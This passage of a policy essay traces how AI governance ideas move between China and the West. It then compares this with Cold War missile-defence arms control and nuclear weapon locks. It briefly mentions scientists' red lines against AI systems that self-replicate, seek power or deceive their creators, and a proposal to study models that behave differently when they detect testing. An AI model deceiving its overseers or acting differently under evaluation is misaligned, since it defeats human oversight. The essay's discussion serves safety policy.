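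The clearest chain of influence Sheehan found leads to Article 20 of the algorithm rules, which protects workers whose schedules and pay are set by software. The article seems out of place in a regulation that is mostly about online content. Chinese sociologists had spent years surveying food delivery drivers, and in September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used their work in a long story about drivers who ran red lights to meet algorithms' deadlines. The story caused a public outcry, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) included protections for these workers in its draft rules in August 2021. Advisers to the drafters told Sheehan that the story and the outcry were the reason.

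This is strong evidence because people who took part in the drafting connected a particular publication to a particular clause. The sociologists often built on the work of American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who studies algorithms as part of culture. American research therefore contributed indirectly to a Chinese regulation, although nobody involved had set out to transfer an American policy.

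Sheehan found a more direct foreign connection for the algorithm registry. While the CAC was consulting experts on the same rules, one expert pointed to New York City's new directory of the algorithms its agencies use. Both systems publish a short description of what each algorithm does, though China's covers companies rather than government agencies. A Chinese law professor, Liu Deliang, had called for an algorithm registry in 2016, and the Chinese government was already used to such filings. New York may therefore have influenced the format of the public entries, but probably not the decision to create a registry.

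The episode does show how easily a foreign idea can enter the process. The CAC has limited technical and legal expertise in AI, so it may consult more than 100 outside experts on one regulation and ask some of them to draft passages. Any one of them who has read about New York can suggest the idea to the drafters.

### Scientists in unofficial talks

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts from rival countries "Track 2 dialogues." The best-known series on AI safety is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University started it in Oxford in October 2023. The group met in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in April 2026, and issued a joint statement each time.

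The statements have become more specific. In Beijing the scientists proposed "red lines". Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* summarises these as a ban on developing systems that can, among other things, replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and to support research on independent ways to verify safety claims, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines.

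The London meeting focused on cyberattacks and biological weapons. In IDAIS's London statement, the scientists predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to agree on thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to put them in a legal agreement instead of relying on voluntary promises. They also wanted the leading AI countries to share warnings about AI-enabled attacks.

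The subject of the London statement made agreement easier. The statement is about terrorists, criminals and other "non-state actors", whom both governments have reason to fear, and it proposes no limits on either government's own cyberattacks.

Scientists can also exchange methods. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, Sheehan suggested that American and Chinese experts discuss how to test models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Such exchanges could improve safety without either country accepting binding limits. Scientists cannot impose those limits themselves, because governments do not have to follow their recommendations.

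### From "red lines" to a speech by Xi

The idea that AI must not escape human control is a test of how much these statements matter. In March 2024 the scientists in Beijing wrote that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later, ministers at the Seoul summit said that severe risks could come from "autonomous replication and adaptation" that happened "without explicit human approval or permission".

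The shared phrase is better evidence of influence than a general reference to safety would be, and the timing fits. But American researchers who test models had been using the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" since 2023, so the ministers' staff may have worked from that research. If the scientists did influence the Seoul statement, an idea from a meeting in Beijing entered a text that the United States and Britain endorsed but China did not.

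Ideas take a longer path into Chinese official texts. In July 2025, IDAIS met in Shanghai on the sidelines of the World AI Conference. Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning warned the conference that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April. On 17 July 2026, Xi told the same conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), the official text, also calls for early warning and emergency response systems.

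The scientists may not deserve all the credit for the change, because similar ideas had appeared in Chinese statements before the first IDAIS meeting. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes a statement that Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, made to the Security Council in July 2023, three months before that meeting. He said that countries should set up "effective risk warning and response mechanisms" and "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur". A Chinese government expert committee had also written in 2021 that humans should keep control of AI.

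IDAIS therefore cannot have introduced the idea to the Chinese government, but it may have helped keep the idea on the agenda or make it more precise. Zheng had a more direct opportunity to influence the leadership, but his briefing is not public, and neither he nor any official has said it led to Xi's wording.

### Translators and analysts

Few American officials read Chinese, so most depend on others to tell them about Chinese rules. In 2013, Western analysts mostly ignored Chinese technology policy. By 2023, they were often publishing translations and commentary within days of a new document's release.

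A good analyst also explains what the words mean in context. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable" (*kekong*), which can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* points out that the phrase "loss of control" (*shikong*) in Xi's speech was new and probably referred to AI systems themselves going wrong. An American official who saw only the English word "control" could easily miss the difference.

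AI has made translation much cheaper. For example, the newsletter Sinocism published a parallel text of Xi's (2026) speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, using a translation by Claude that a human had edited. Cheaper translation makes foreign rules easier to find, but their text can still mislead readers, as the published rules on China's algorithm registry show.

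Chinese analysts seem to bring in more foreign ideas than their American counterparts do. Sheehan reports that almost every early article about deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. The first, in August 2018, described a Pentagon project to detect fake videos. He also reports that Chinese policy analysts hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act, but it progressed so slowly that China had to write its first rules without it. In the United States, by contrast, he found that people often dismissed Chinese rules as irrelevant or used them as a political prop, which limits what translations can achieve there.

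### Companies

A company that sells in several countries has to understand each country's rules. Following the strictest rule everywhere is sometimes cheaper than making separate versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", because EU rules have often become the common standard. The company may then ask its own government to adopt the foreign rule so that its domestic competitors face the same costs.

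Companies can often easily run an AI service differently in each country, which weakens this effect. ByteDance, for instance, does not by default add the visible labels China requires to videos made with the generator it offers abroad.

Companies also bring foreign ideas into domestic debates and change them to suit their interests. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute published a report on AI-generated media that described American and European proposals to regulate deepfakes. It argued that the word "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and suggested "deep synthesis" instead. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report, but in January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of its draft rules.

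Sheehan could not establish how the term reached the drafters. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials may have picked it up themselves. The change may have partly backfired. Tencent had drawn attention to many harmless uses of synthetic media, and the rules ended up covering AI-generated text and image editing as well as face swaps.

Companies showed the same self-interest at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments for shared rules, including ways to report AI incidents across borders. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the requirements they proposed would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. Clement Delangue, whose company Hugging Face distributes open models, told the same meeting that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. Governments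 that learn about safety from companies will hear different ideas depending on which companies they ask.

### Standards bodies and scientific panels

International standards bodies give rivals a routine reason to work on the same text. The main committee for AI, known as SC 42, belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An American organisation runs its secretariat, and China is a voting member. In December 2023 the two bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems. China adopted the same text as a national standard in 2024. This is copying in Dolowitz and Marsh's sense, although Chinese experts had helped to write the text.

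The standard was easy to adopt because it mostly covers procedures, such as assigning responsibility and reviewing risks. It does not define which abilities make a model too dangerous to release. It was also not enough for the EU, whose standards bodies began writing a separate one for the AI Act, partly because the Act covers the safety of particular products, while the international standard covers how organisations are managed.

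Companies also write technical rules together outside these official bodies. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, announced new projects from both OpenAI and Alibaba. Alibaba's project provides isolated environments for running AI agents, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). A shared tool like this can spread a safety practice without either government adopting a policy.

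Scientific reports spread evidence more than policy ideas. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit, and both Yao and Zhang contributed to the 2026 edition. It gives officials in different countries the same summary of what researchers know about AI risks. It makes no specific policy recommendations, and Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that Bengio said the next step was up to policymakers. Rival governments can accept the report more easily because it doesn't recommend specific policies, but they can also draw opposite conclusions from it.

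The United Nations also has a scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members include Americans and Chinese. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the organisers of a UN dialogue on AI governance that summer drew on more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety as their first priority, but governments put building countries' capacity to use AI first.

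Singapore is another meeting place. Its AI safety institute published *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in July 2026, with sections on assessing loss of control and on secure facilities for testing models. Rivals can agree on research priorities more easily than on limits, because a government can accept priorities without giving anything up.

Several of these projects involve the same people. Bengio helped found IDAIS, leads the international report and co-chairs the UN panel. Yao also helped found IDAIS and is one of the experts behind China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. These overlapping roles help ideas spread quickly, but they also mean that similar passages in several documents do not show that different groups reached the same conclusion independently.

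### Can these messengers speak freely?

Chinese experts work within limits that the Communist Party sets. Sheehan found that the debate about AI rules was unusually open, perhaps because the subject was technical and no ministry had long-established interests to defend. But few participants would go against the party's ideology, and nobody would propose something that contradicted Xi's known wishes.

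The messenger's identity matters too. Chinese officials accepted the complaint about delivery algorithms when it came from scholars and a magazine, but police often detained drivers who led strikes over similar problems. A Chinese scientist who takes part in a foreign dialogue may therefore be saying only what the authorities allow.

The conversation can still be useful, because American experts learn something about the Chinese government when they learn which risks Chinese scientists are free to discuss. Kyle Chan of Brookings has argued that official talks matter because people in China need a "green light from the top". But a scientist's warning about loss of control is weaker evidence of the state's intentions than a rule or a budget. Some Western experts are also constrained, because they work for AI companies or depend on them for money and access to models.

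People who want cooperation also have reasons to overstate how much experts have achieved. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI, compiled its list of Chinese statements as evidence that China wants to coordinate. The quotations are useful, but the list leaves out discouraging statements. It also dates the founding of China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes to June 2025, which is four months too late.

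Journalists can make similar mistakes. Xi said at the White House on 24 September 2026 that AI must always remain "under human control". Roytburg presented the idea as borrowed from speakers at the Security Council the day before, including Bengio. But Xi had said almost the same thing in Shanghai in July, so the speakers cannot have been his source.

Someone could make similar claims about the channel for reporting AI incidents that the two governments agreed on that month. The London scientists had called in April for countries to share warnings about attacks, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the Security Council for a global alert system. However, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng earlier that week, and said that the United States had proposed the notification system. The scientists could have influenced the American proposal,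 but no known document or participant connects it to them. Governments have also used hotlines for other dangers for decades, so Bessent's staff could have proposed one without a suggestion from AI scientists.

### Political limits on contact

Research contact between the United States and China has become harder. In December 2024 they renewed their main science agreement for five years, but limited it to basic research and excluded sensitive technologies such as AI. It covers cooperation between government agencies, so university scientists can still work together outside it. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. American export controls also discourage contact with Chinese institutions on the Entity List.

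More recent measures have added to the distrust without directly banning research contact. In October 2026 the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their computer systems. In November the United States and nine partners agreed to coordinate more closely on sensitive technologies, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry, and its headline is a fairly clear sign that the ministry disapproves of the agreement.

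None of the five IDAIS meetings took place in the United States. That may be a coincidence, but meetings in Europe or Singapore spare Chinese scientists a politically awkward trip to America. They also make American officials less likely to drop in. Very few officials in Washington or Beijing have the access to the other country's AI experts that Salinas, the Bolivian budget director, had to the architect of Chile's pension reform.

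## What happened when nuclear arms control ideas crossed the Cold War divide?

American and Soviet scientists also met under close political supervision, but they kept talking about nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War. In 1972 their governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which tightly limited defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that the thinking behind the treaty spread to Moscow from a group of American experts. If that is right, the Soviet Union took a safety idea from its main enemy in the most dangerous area of their rivalry.

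Adler describes a sequence in which experts develop an idea, their own government selects it, and it then spreads abroad. The experts formed a national epistemic community whose members belonged to several factions that often disagreed. They had unusual influence because nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons. Leaders could not learn from experience what such a war would be like or how to prevent it, so they relied on theories and models.

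### Why a defence could look dangerous

In 1946 the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. During the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and others at RAND, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, studied whether American bombers and missiles would survive a surprise attack. If they would not, an enemy might be tempted to strike first.

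The economist Thomas Schelling and other arms control theorists applied the same reasoning to the enemy's weapons. A Soviet leader who expected to lose his missiles in a surprise attack might fire them first in a crisis, so the United States would be safer if Soviet missiles could survive an attack too. The theorists wanted two kinds of stability, which Cameron (2025) defines in *Negotiating Primacy*. Crisis stability means neither side has much incentive to strike first when tension is high, and arms-race stability means neither has much incentive to build more weapons.

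Missile defence threatens both. Suppose, in a simplified example, that two countries each have 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, and that a surprise attack would destroy 80% of the victim's missiles. The victim could still fire back with 200. Now suppose that one country builds a defence that can stop 200 warheads. If *N* is the number of missiles the other country has, *s* the share that survives a first strike and *D* the number of warheads the defence can stop, the number that get through in retaliation is

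max(0, sN − D).

With these numbers, the result is zero. Against an attack by all 1,000 missiles, the same defence would let 800 through, which is enough to destroy any country. The defence could therefore protect a country completely if it strikes first, but is nearly useless if it waits to be attacked. The country's rival can work this out and may decide to fire early.

The rival could also build more missiles. If a first strike could still destroy 80% of them, the rival would need 2,000 missiles to get 200 warheads through again. Two hundred interceptors would have prompted it to add 1,000 missiles, which the first country would see as a new threat. Real defences were unreliable, but planners on the other side could not safely assume they would fail.

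Many American officers found this theory odd. As the historian Marc Trachtenberg explains, it seemed to imply that the United States should perhaps avoid aiming at Soviet weapons and leave its own cities undefended, even if it could protect them.

### An unfinished victory in Washington

The theory quickly became popular. In 1960 the journal *Daedalus* published a special issue on arms control, and the expanded book version sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies. The following year, several members of the community joined or advised John F. Kennedy's administration. Jerome Wiesner, who became Kennedy's science adviser, had earlier directed the staff of a government study of civil defence and concluded that no practical effort could protect Americans in an all-out nuclear war.

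Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, came to worry about what he called an "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side's weapons led the other to build more. But policymakers in Washington never fully accepted this theory. In September 1967 McNamara himself announced a limited missile defence called Sentinel, with 15 sites planned for the continental United States and one each in Alaska and Hawaii. Congress and the military had pressed for a defence, and McNamara justified this one mainly as protection against China.

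Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would mostly protect missile silos instead of cities. That fitted the theory better, because it would help American missiles survive a first strike. Most scientists who spoke publicly on the subject still opposed it. Herman Kahn, a strategist who supported missile defence, estimated that about 90% of them were against it. In August 1969 the Senate approved funding for Safeguard by a single vote.

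### How Moscow changed its mind

Soviet experts heard the American arguments at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. At first these arguments had little effect. At official talks in 1958 on preventing surprise attacks, Western delegates often expected to persuade the Soviet side by logic alone. RAND analysts who studied Soviet military writing in the early 1960s found no sign of interest in this technical approach to arms control.

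At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race. According to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), American scientists argued in talks that year that a determined enemy could defeat a missile defence, and that building one would stimulate an arms race. They proposed a treaty to limit such systems. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade their government to support the idea. Paul Doty of Harvard also organised a smaller group of Soviet and American experts, which met regularly for ten years from 1965.

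Soviet leaders took much longer to persuade. In November 1964 the army paraded what appeared to be an interceptor missile, and the Soviet Union began building a missile defence around Moscow. The next important meeting took place on 23–25 June 1967, when Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey (Foreign Service Journal, 2020). McNamara explained there why the United States would respond to a Soviet defence by building more offensive missiles. By McNamara's account, Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral and offence was immoral.

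Kosygin's view was not unreasonable. An interceptor kills nobody, and the Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War. The United States also had many more long-range missiles at the time, so a freeze would have preserved its lead.

A year after Glassboro, Moscow agreed to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, and by then Soviet negotiators were the ones pressing for a treaty on missile defence. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 banned nationwide defences and limited each country to two sites, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Two years later, the two governments reduced the limit to one site per country. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, leaving the United States with roughly 1,050 on land and the Soviet Union with roughly 1,600.

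The treaty closely matched what the American theorists had recommended. Each government agreed to leave most of its people exposed to the other's missiles.

### Ideas or interests?

The resemblance alone does not show that the American ideas caused the Soviet change. Adler lists several other reasons for Soviet leaders to sign an arms control treaty. They believed the Americans were well ahead in technology, and they wanted to lock in the rough equality that their build-up had achieved. They also hoped to improve relations with the West and spend less on weapons.

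The timing supports this objection. Kosygin still rejected the American argument more than three years after Udaipur, but his government agreed to talks within a year after McNamara announced Sentinel. A Soviet leader did not need Schelling's theory to see the advantage of stopping an American system that might work better than his own. Realist scholars, who explain agreements mainly by power and interest, would expect this sequence.

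However, Christopher Bluth, a specialist on Soviet strategy, argues that Soviet military doctrine began to change earlier, in 1964 and 1965. Adler supports this by citing a series of Soviet articles from those years that discussed possible changes in doctrine. The articles appeared after the first discussions at Udaipur and before Sentinel, but they concerned doctrine in general, so they are weak evidence of a new view of missile defence.

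Von Hippel provides the best evidence for Adler's account because he names people who had heard the argument and could take it to the Soviet leadership. That evidence would be stronger with a memo in which Artsimovich or Millionshchikov made the case, or testimony from an official they persuaded. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study, argues that the talks made Soviet negotiators more willing to propose extensive limits, but doubts that the talks were necessary for the final outcome.

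Ideas and interests may both have been necessary. Interests can explain why Moscow wanted to restrain the Americans, but they don't so easily explain why it accepted equal limits on a defence it had already started to build. The scientists had given it a reason to see such limits as useful in themselves. Learning usually needs a trigger, and Sentinel may have been one, because it gave Soviet leaders a reason to reconsider an argument their own scientists already knew.

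Historians have also objected that American leaders did not negotiate mainly to achieve stability. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees arms control as part of a broader effort by both superpowers to prevent war and preserve their dominance. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, for example, made it harder for West Germany to develop its own bomb, a prospect Moscow greatly feared. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty aimed to stop still more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The superpowers' shared interest in both treaties had little to do with Schelling's theory.

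Nixon's motives in 1972 were also mixed. He had wanted a missile defence partly as something to bargain with, since the Soviet Union was building offensive missiles quickly. But the narrow Senate vote showed that new weapons would be hard to fund while the country was turning against the Vietnam War. By late 1970 the talks had stalled, Nixon had made little progress on Vietnam or China, and he needed a diplomatic success. His administration sped up the negotiations and reached a framework agreement in May 1971.

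After signing the treaty, Nixon told Congress that it "enhanced the security of both nations". In private he shared many of his critics' doubts and believed that American strength was what held back communism. He may have used Schelling's argument to justify a decision he had already made for other reasons, like a Chinese official who cites a foreign law to explain a finished rule. Even so, the theory had some influence, because it made the treaty easier to defend.

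The United States also kept improving the weapons that the agreements did not limit. Its main advantage was in multiple warheads, which let one missile attack several targets. These warheads worked against stability because they made a successful first strike more plausible. The administration expected to have about 3,200 of them by 1977. It wanted them partly to reassure allies who depended on American protection and might otherwise build their own bombs. Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" by counting weapons and neglecting technology.

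Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, warns that governments often use arms control talks to pursue competitive aims. A government can accept a rival's proposal because it limits the rival more than itself, so negotiations are poor evidence that two countries have come to think alike. Maurer also notes a shortage of Soviet documents, which makes it hard to establish what Soviet leaders believed.

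### The same words, read differently

By the 1980s both governments spoke of "strategic stability", but each defined it to suit its own position. Ronald Reagan's administration called the largest Soviet missiles destabilising and wanted fewer of them. It said much less about the growing ability of American missiles to destroy Soviet ones, or about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that Reagan announced in 1983 and critics called "Star Wars".

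The Soviet Union used an older version of the concept to argue against Reagan's build-up. Cameron describes this as a more traditional view of stability, and the American theorists of the 1960s would have recognised much of it. Moscow was now defending an idea that American experts had invented and Kosygin had rejected. But the traditional definition also favoured the Soviet position, so its use does not prove that Soviet leaders believed it.

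The treaty outlasted the Soviet Union. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts that Bill Clinton tried to amend it to allow a small defence against accidental launches or attacks by a country with only a few missiles. The negotiations failed, and George W. Bush withdrew the United States in 2002, although Russia wanted to keep the treaty. A country may therefore abandon a safety idea it exported while the country that adopted it still wants to keep it.

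### Why a closed state could act quickly

Soviet scientists could attend Pugwash meetings only with the Communist Party's permission. In January 1960, for example, Joseph Rotblat, a British physicist who helped run Pugwash, proposed by letter a meeting in Geneva to help settle technical disagreements in the official talks on a nuclear test ban. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had to ask the party's Central Committee whether he could send a delegation. The question reached the committee's Secretariat, one of the most powerful bodies in the country, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter.

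Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that this centralised system had an unexpected advantage for people with new ideas. Soviet leaders were hard to reach, but a leader who was persuaded could change policy without first winning over a parliament, voters or the press. In the United States, foreign scientists and domestic campaigners could approach many more people, but none of those people could change policy alone.

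A network of scientists and disarmament campaigners from several countries had considerable success in Moscow in the 1980s, particularly on nuclear testing and missile defence. Evgenii Velikhov, a Soviet physicist, led a committee of scientists against the nuclear threat and became an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1983, members of the Federation of American Scientists travelled to Moscow to discuss the US missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), with Velikhov and his colleagues.

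Two years later Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests, but the United States continued its own. In 1986 Velikhov helped arrange for American seismologists from a private environmental group to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site. Their presence showed that Moscow would accept foreign monitoring on its territory, which American officials had long doubted. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987 after Washington declined to join the moratorium.

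After 1989 the Soviet Union, and then Russia, became much more open. Advocates of disarmament could organise freely, speak to journalists and lobby elected politicians, but they found it harder to get their policies adopted because more people, including opponents of disarmament, now influenced each decision. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin proposed a joint global missile defence that would draw on SDI, although Soviet scientists had spent years arguing against such systems.

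In a centralised government, an adviser with a bad idea can benefit from the same access as one with a good idea, and the next leader can reverse a policy as quickly as the last one adopted it. Evangelista's paradox therefore does not mean that centralised governments make better decisions. The paradox also depends on the leader's willingness to listen. Velikhov had a much better chance to influence policy under Gorbachev than he would have had under a leader who wanted no change.

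### Sharing locks with a rival

Governments could also share nuclear safety measures without treaties. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons in Europe with permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without a code. American officials worried that an allied soldier, a rebellious officer or a thief might otherwise use a weapon. They also had reason to want locks on Soviet weapons, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could start a nuclear war just as easily.

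A simple PAL with a four-digit code has only 10,000 combinations, so a thief with enough time could try them all. Later versions used longer codes and disabled the weapon after a few wrong attempts. If a lock has a six-digit code and allows five attempts, a thief guessing at random has a 1 in 200,000 chance of opening it.

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described permissive action links (PALs) in a speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. He explained what these locks on nuclear weapons were for. People often say that the United States gave PALs to the Soviet Union, but the public record doesn't show that it supplied a lock or the plans for one.

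The Soviet Union later installed its own locks, but this is only weak evidence that it borrowed the idea. Its leaders already kept tight control of warheads and had good reasons to fear unauthorised use. The timing is consistent with borrowing, but a shared problem could explain the locks equally well. Evidence that Soviet engineers or officials had discussed McNaughton's speech before designing their locks would strengthen the case for borrowing.

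In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared this episode with later American dealings with Russia, China and Pakistan to ask when countries share nuclear safety and security technology with rivals. Motives alone do not explain the differences between the cases, because Washington had an interest in preventing accidents and theft in all four countries.

Ding argues that much depends on the technology. A government can use a speech to pass on a simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a weapon. More advanced safety devices are part of the weapon's design, so explaining them may reveal how the weapon works. The recipient may also need tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by working together and cannot easily write down. Scientists on the two sides then need enough contact and trust to cooperate without giving away more than they intend.

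American and Russian scientists had that kind of relationship in the 1990s. In 1988 weapons specialists from each country had measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, and after the Soviet Union collapsed their laboratories worked together to protect Russian nuclear material from theft. The United States paid for much of the equipment. Russia's need for money and American fears about unguarded uranium and plutonium also made cooperation easier, so it is hard to tell how much trust contributed.

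Pakistan accepted American training and equipment after the attacks of September 2001, but kept Americans away from its weapons. Pakistani officials feared that an American lock could contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their arsenal. A further difficulty with complex technology is that the country receiving it has to trust the supplier as well.

Ding's distinction also applies to the debate over what AI safety institutes could share with China. Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident is closer to McNaughton's speech, while working together to draw out an unreleased model's most dangerous abilities is closer to explaining how a modern warhead works.

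Contact was weakest with China. American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began exchanges in the mid-1990s, but the Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request for help with permissive action links (PALs), which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The exchanges ended amid accusations that China had stolen American weapons secrets. Cooperation later resumed on the less sensitive task of protecting nuclear material, and in 2016 the two governments opened a joint training centre near Beijing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, reports (2026) that strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation. In July 2026 NTI held unofficial talks with Chinese experts at the same centre.

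## What makes a government borrow from a rival, or refuse to?

When Chinese officials asked for help with nuclear locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration could refuse because the designs were secret. AI rules are mostly public. A Chinese ministry can read California's law on frontier models, and an American senator can read a translation of China's labelling standard, without asking the other government for anything. The choice therefore lies with the potential borrower, and five conditions could plausibly affect it:

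- cost to domestic firms, including delays and lost customers as well as the expense of complying;
- fit with existing law, meaning whether an agency already has the powers and staff to run the policy;
- usefulness for local aims, which may differ from the original ones;
- visibility of the rival's authorship, or how easily people would recognise the policy as the rival's;
- market pressure, where companies or trading partners give a government a reason to match a foreign rule.

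### The four instruments compared

The table applies these conditions to the four instruments. The entries are judgements, and the last row covers only borrowing between China and the Western governments.

| | Labels | Registration | Evaluations | AI safety institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to domestic firms | Low for AI developers, higher for platforms that must check uploads | Low for a notice, high if a launch must wait for officials | High, but the largest American companies already run them | Almost none |
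| Fit with existing law | Good in China and the EU; weaker in the US, where courts limit compelled speech | Good in China, poor in the US | Fair, since most frontier testing is voluntary | Good, since most need no new law |
| Usefulness for local aims | High, against fraud and false news | High for China's internet regulator, lower for American officials | High for officials worried about hacking or weapons | High for governments that want a place in international talks |
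| Visibility of the rival's authorship | Low | High for China's system | Moderate, since most authors are companies and researchers | High, but the original was British |
| Market pressure | Some, from the EU | Little, and mostly against | Little | None |
| Borrowing between China and the West | Little evidence | None shown for the registry | Clear, by a Chinese laboratory | Clear for the institute, not for its testing |

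Conditions are most favourable for labelling rules, but there is little evidence that governments borrowed them from each other. A government is likely to think of a cheap, useful rule by itself, especially if it already has an agency to enforce it. Favourable conditions therefore make similar rules more likely without making borrowing more likely. Borrowing is easier to detect when the idea is less obvious, as with the yellow and red lines that Shanghai AI Lab adapted from Western frameworks.

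Cost and poor fit with American law were probably enough to defeat registration in the United States. Its association with China may have made refusal easier, but isn't needed to explain it, since the US government also did not adopt the national registry that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, which had no visible link to China.

The visible foreign origin of AI safety institutes probably helped the idea spread to China. China wanted a body that foreign governments would recognise as the counterpart of their own, so an original design would have been less useful. It also helped that Beijing could point to Britain and several other countries instead of the United States. A visible foreign origin puts off a government that wants to look independent, but it can attract one that wants to join a group.

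An organisation's willingness to borrow evaluation policies depends partly on how much they would constrain it. Shanghai AI Lab could adopt Western risk thresholds with little disruption to its own work because it mostly tested other organisations' models. Chinese companies that might have had to delay their own products left thresholds out of their joint commitments. American companies had earlier accepted the risk of similar delays, but they had written the policies themselves and could choose where to set the thresholds.

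Whether a foreign idea fits existing law also helps explain whether a government borrows it. ChinaFile's mid-2026 discussion *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* includes the observation that neither China nor the United States has departed from how it regulated the internet. China has issued dozens of documents that control information and regulate the market, while the United States has mostly relied on companies, lawsuits and existing agencies. Either country will have trouble adopting an idea that needs a different kind of state.

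Four instruments are too few to rank five conditions. Even if each condition were only present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and four cases can cover at most four. The cases do suggest that market pressure is unnecessary, since institutes spread without it. In both clear cases of borrowing, the policy was useful to the borrower, but this evidence is partly circular because outsiders tend to infer that a policy was useful from its adoption.

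### The Brussels effect

The best-known theory of market pressure is the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules through companies. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gives the conditions for it:

- The EU must have a large market that foreign companies do not want to leave.
- It must have regulators able to write and enforce detailed rules.
- It must be willing to set stricter rules than other governments.
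- The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, but investors can take their capital elsewhere.
- The company's product or conduct must be hard to divide, so that following different rules in different markets is illegal, impractical or too expensive.

If these conditions hold, a company that wants European customers applies the EU rule everywhere, which Bradford calls the de facto effect. If the company then persuades its own government to write the EU standard into law, the result is the de jure effect.

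Bradford places this between cooperation and coercion, because the EU threatens nobody but companies still feel they have little choice. It resembles the softer coercion that Simmons and colleagues describe. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued that disagreement between great powers produces competing standards. Bradford replies that companies can converge on the strictest rule while governments still disagree, so a country could end up with a rival's rule that its own government never chose.

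Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the proposed AI Act. They break the company's decision into two steps: whether to stay in the EU, and if so, whether to sell a separate version elsewhere. In a simplified form, a company that stays will sell one version everywhere if

L + C < D,

where L is the profit it would lose outside the EU by selling the compliant version there, C is the extra cost of complying there, and D is the cost of making and running a second version.

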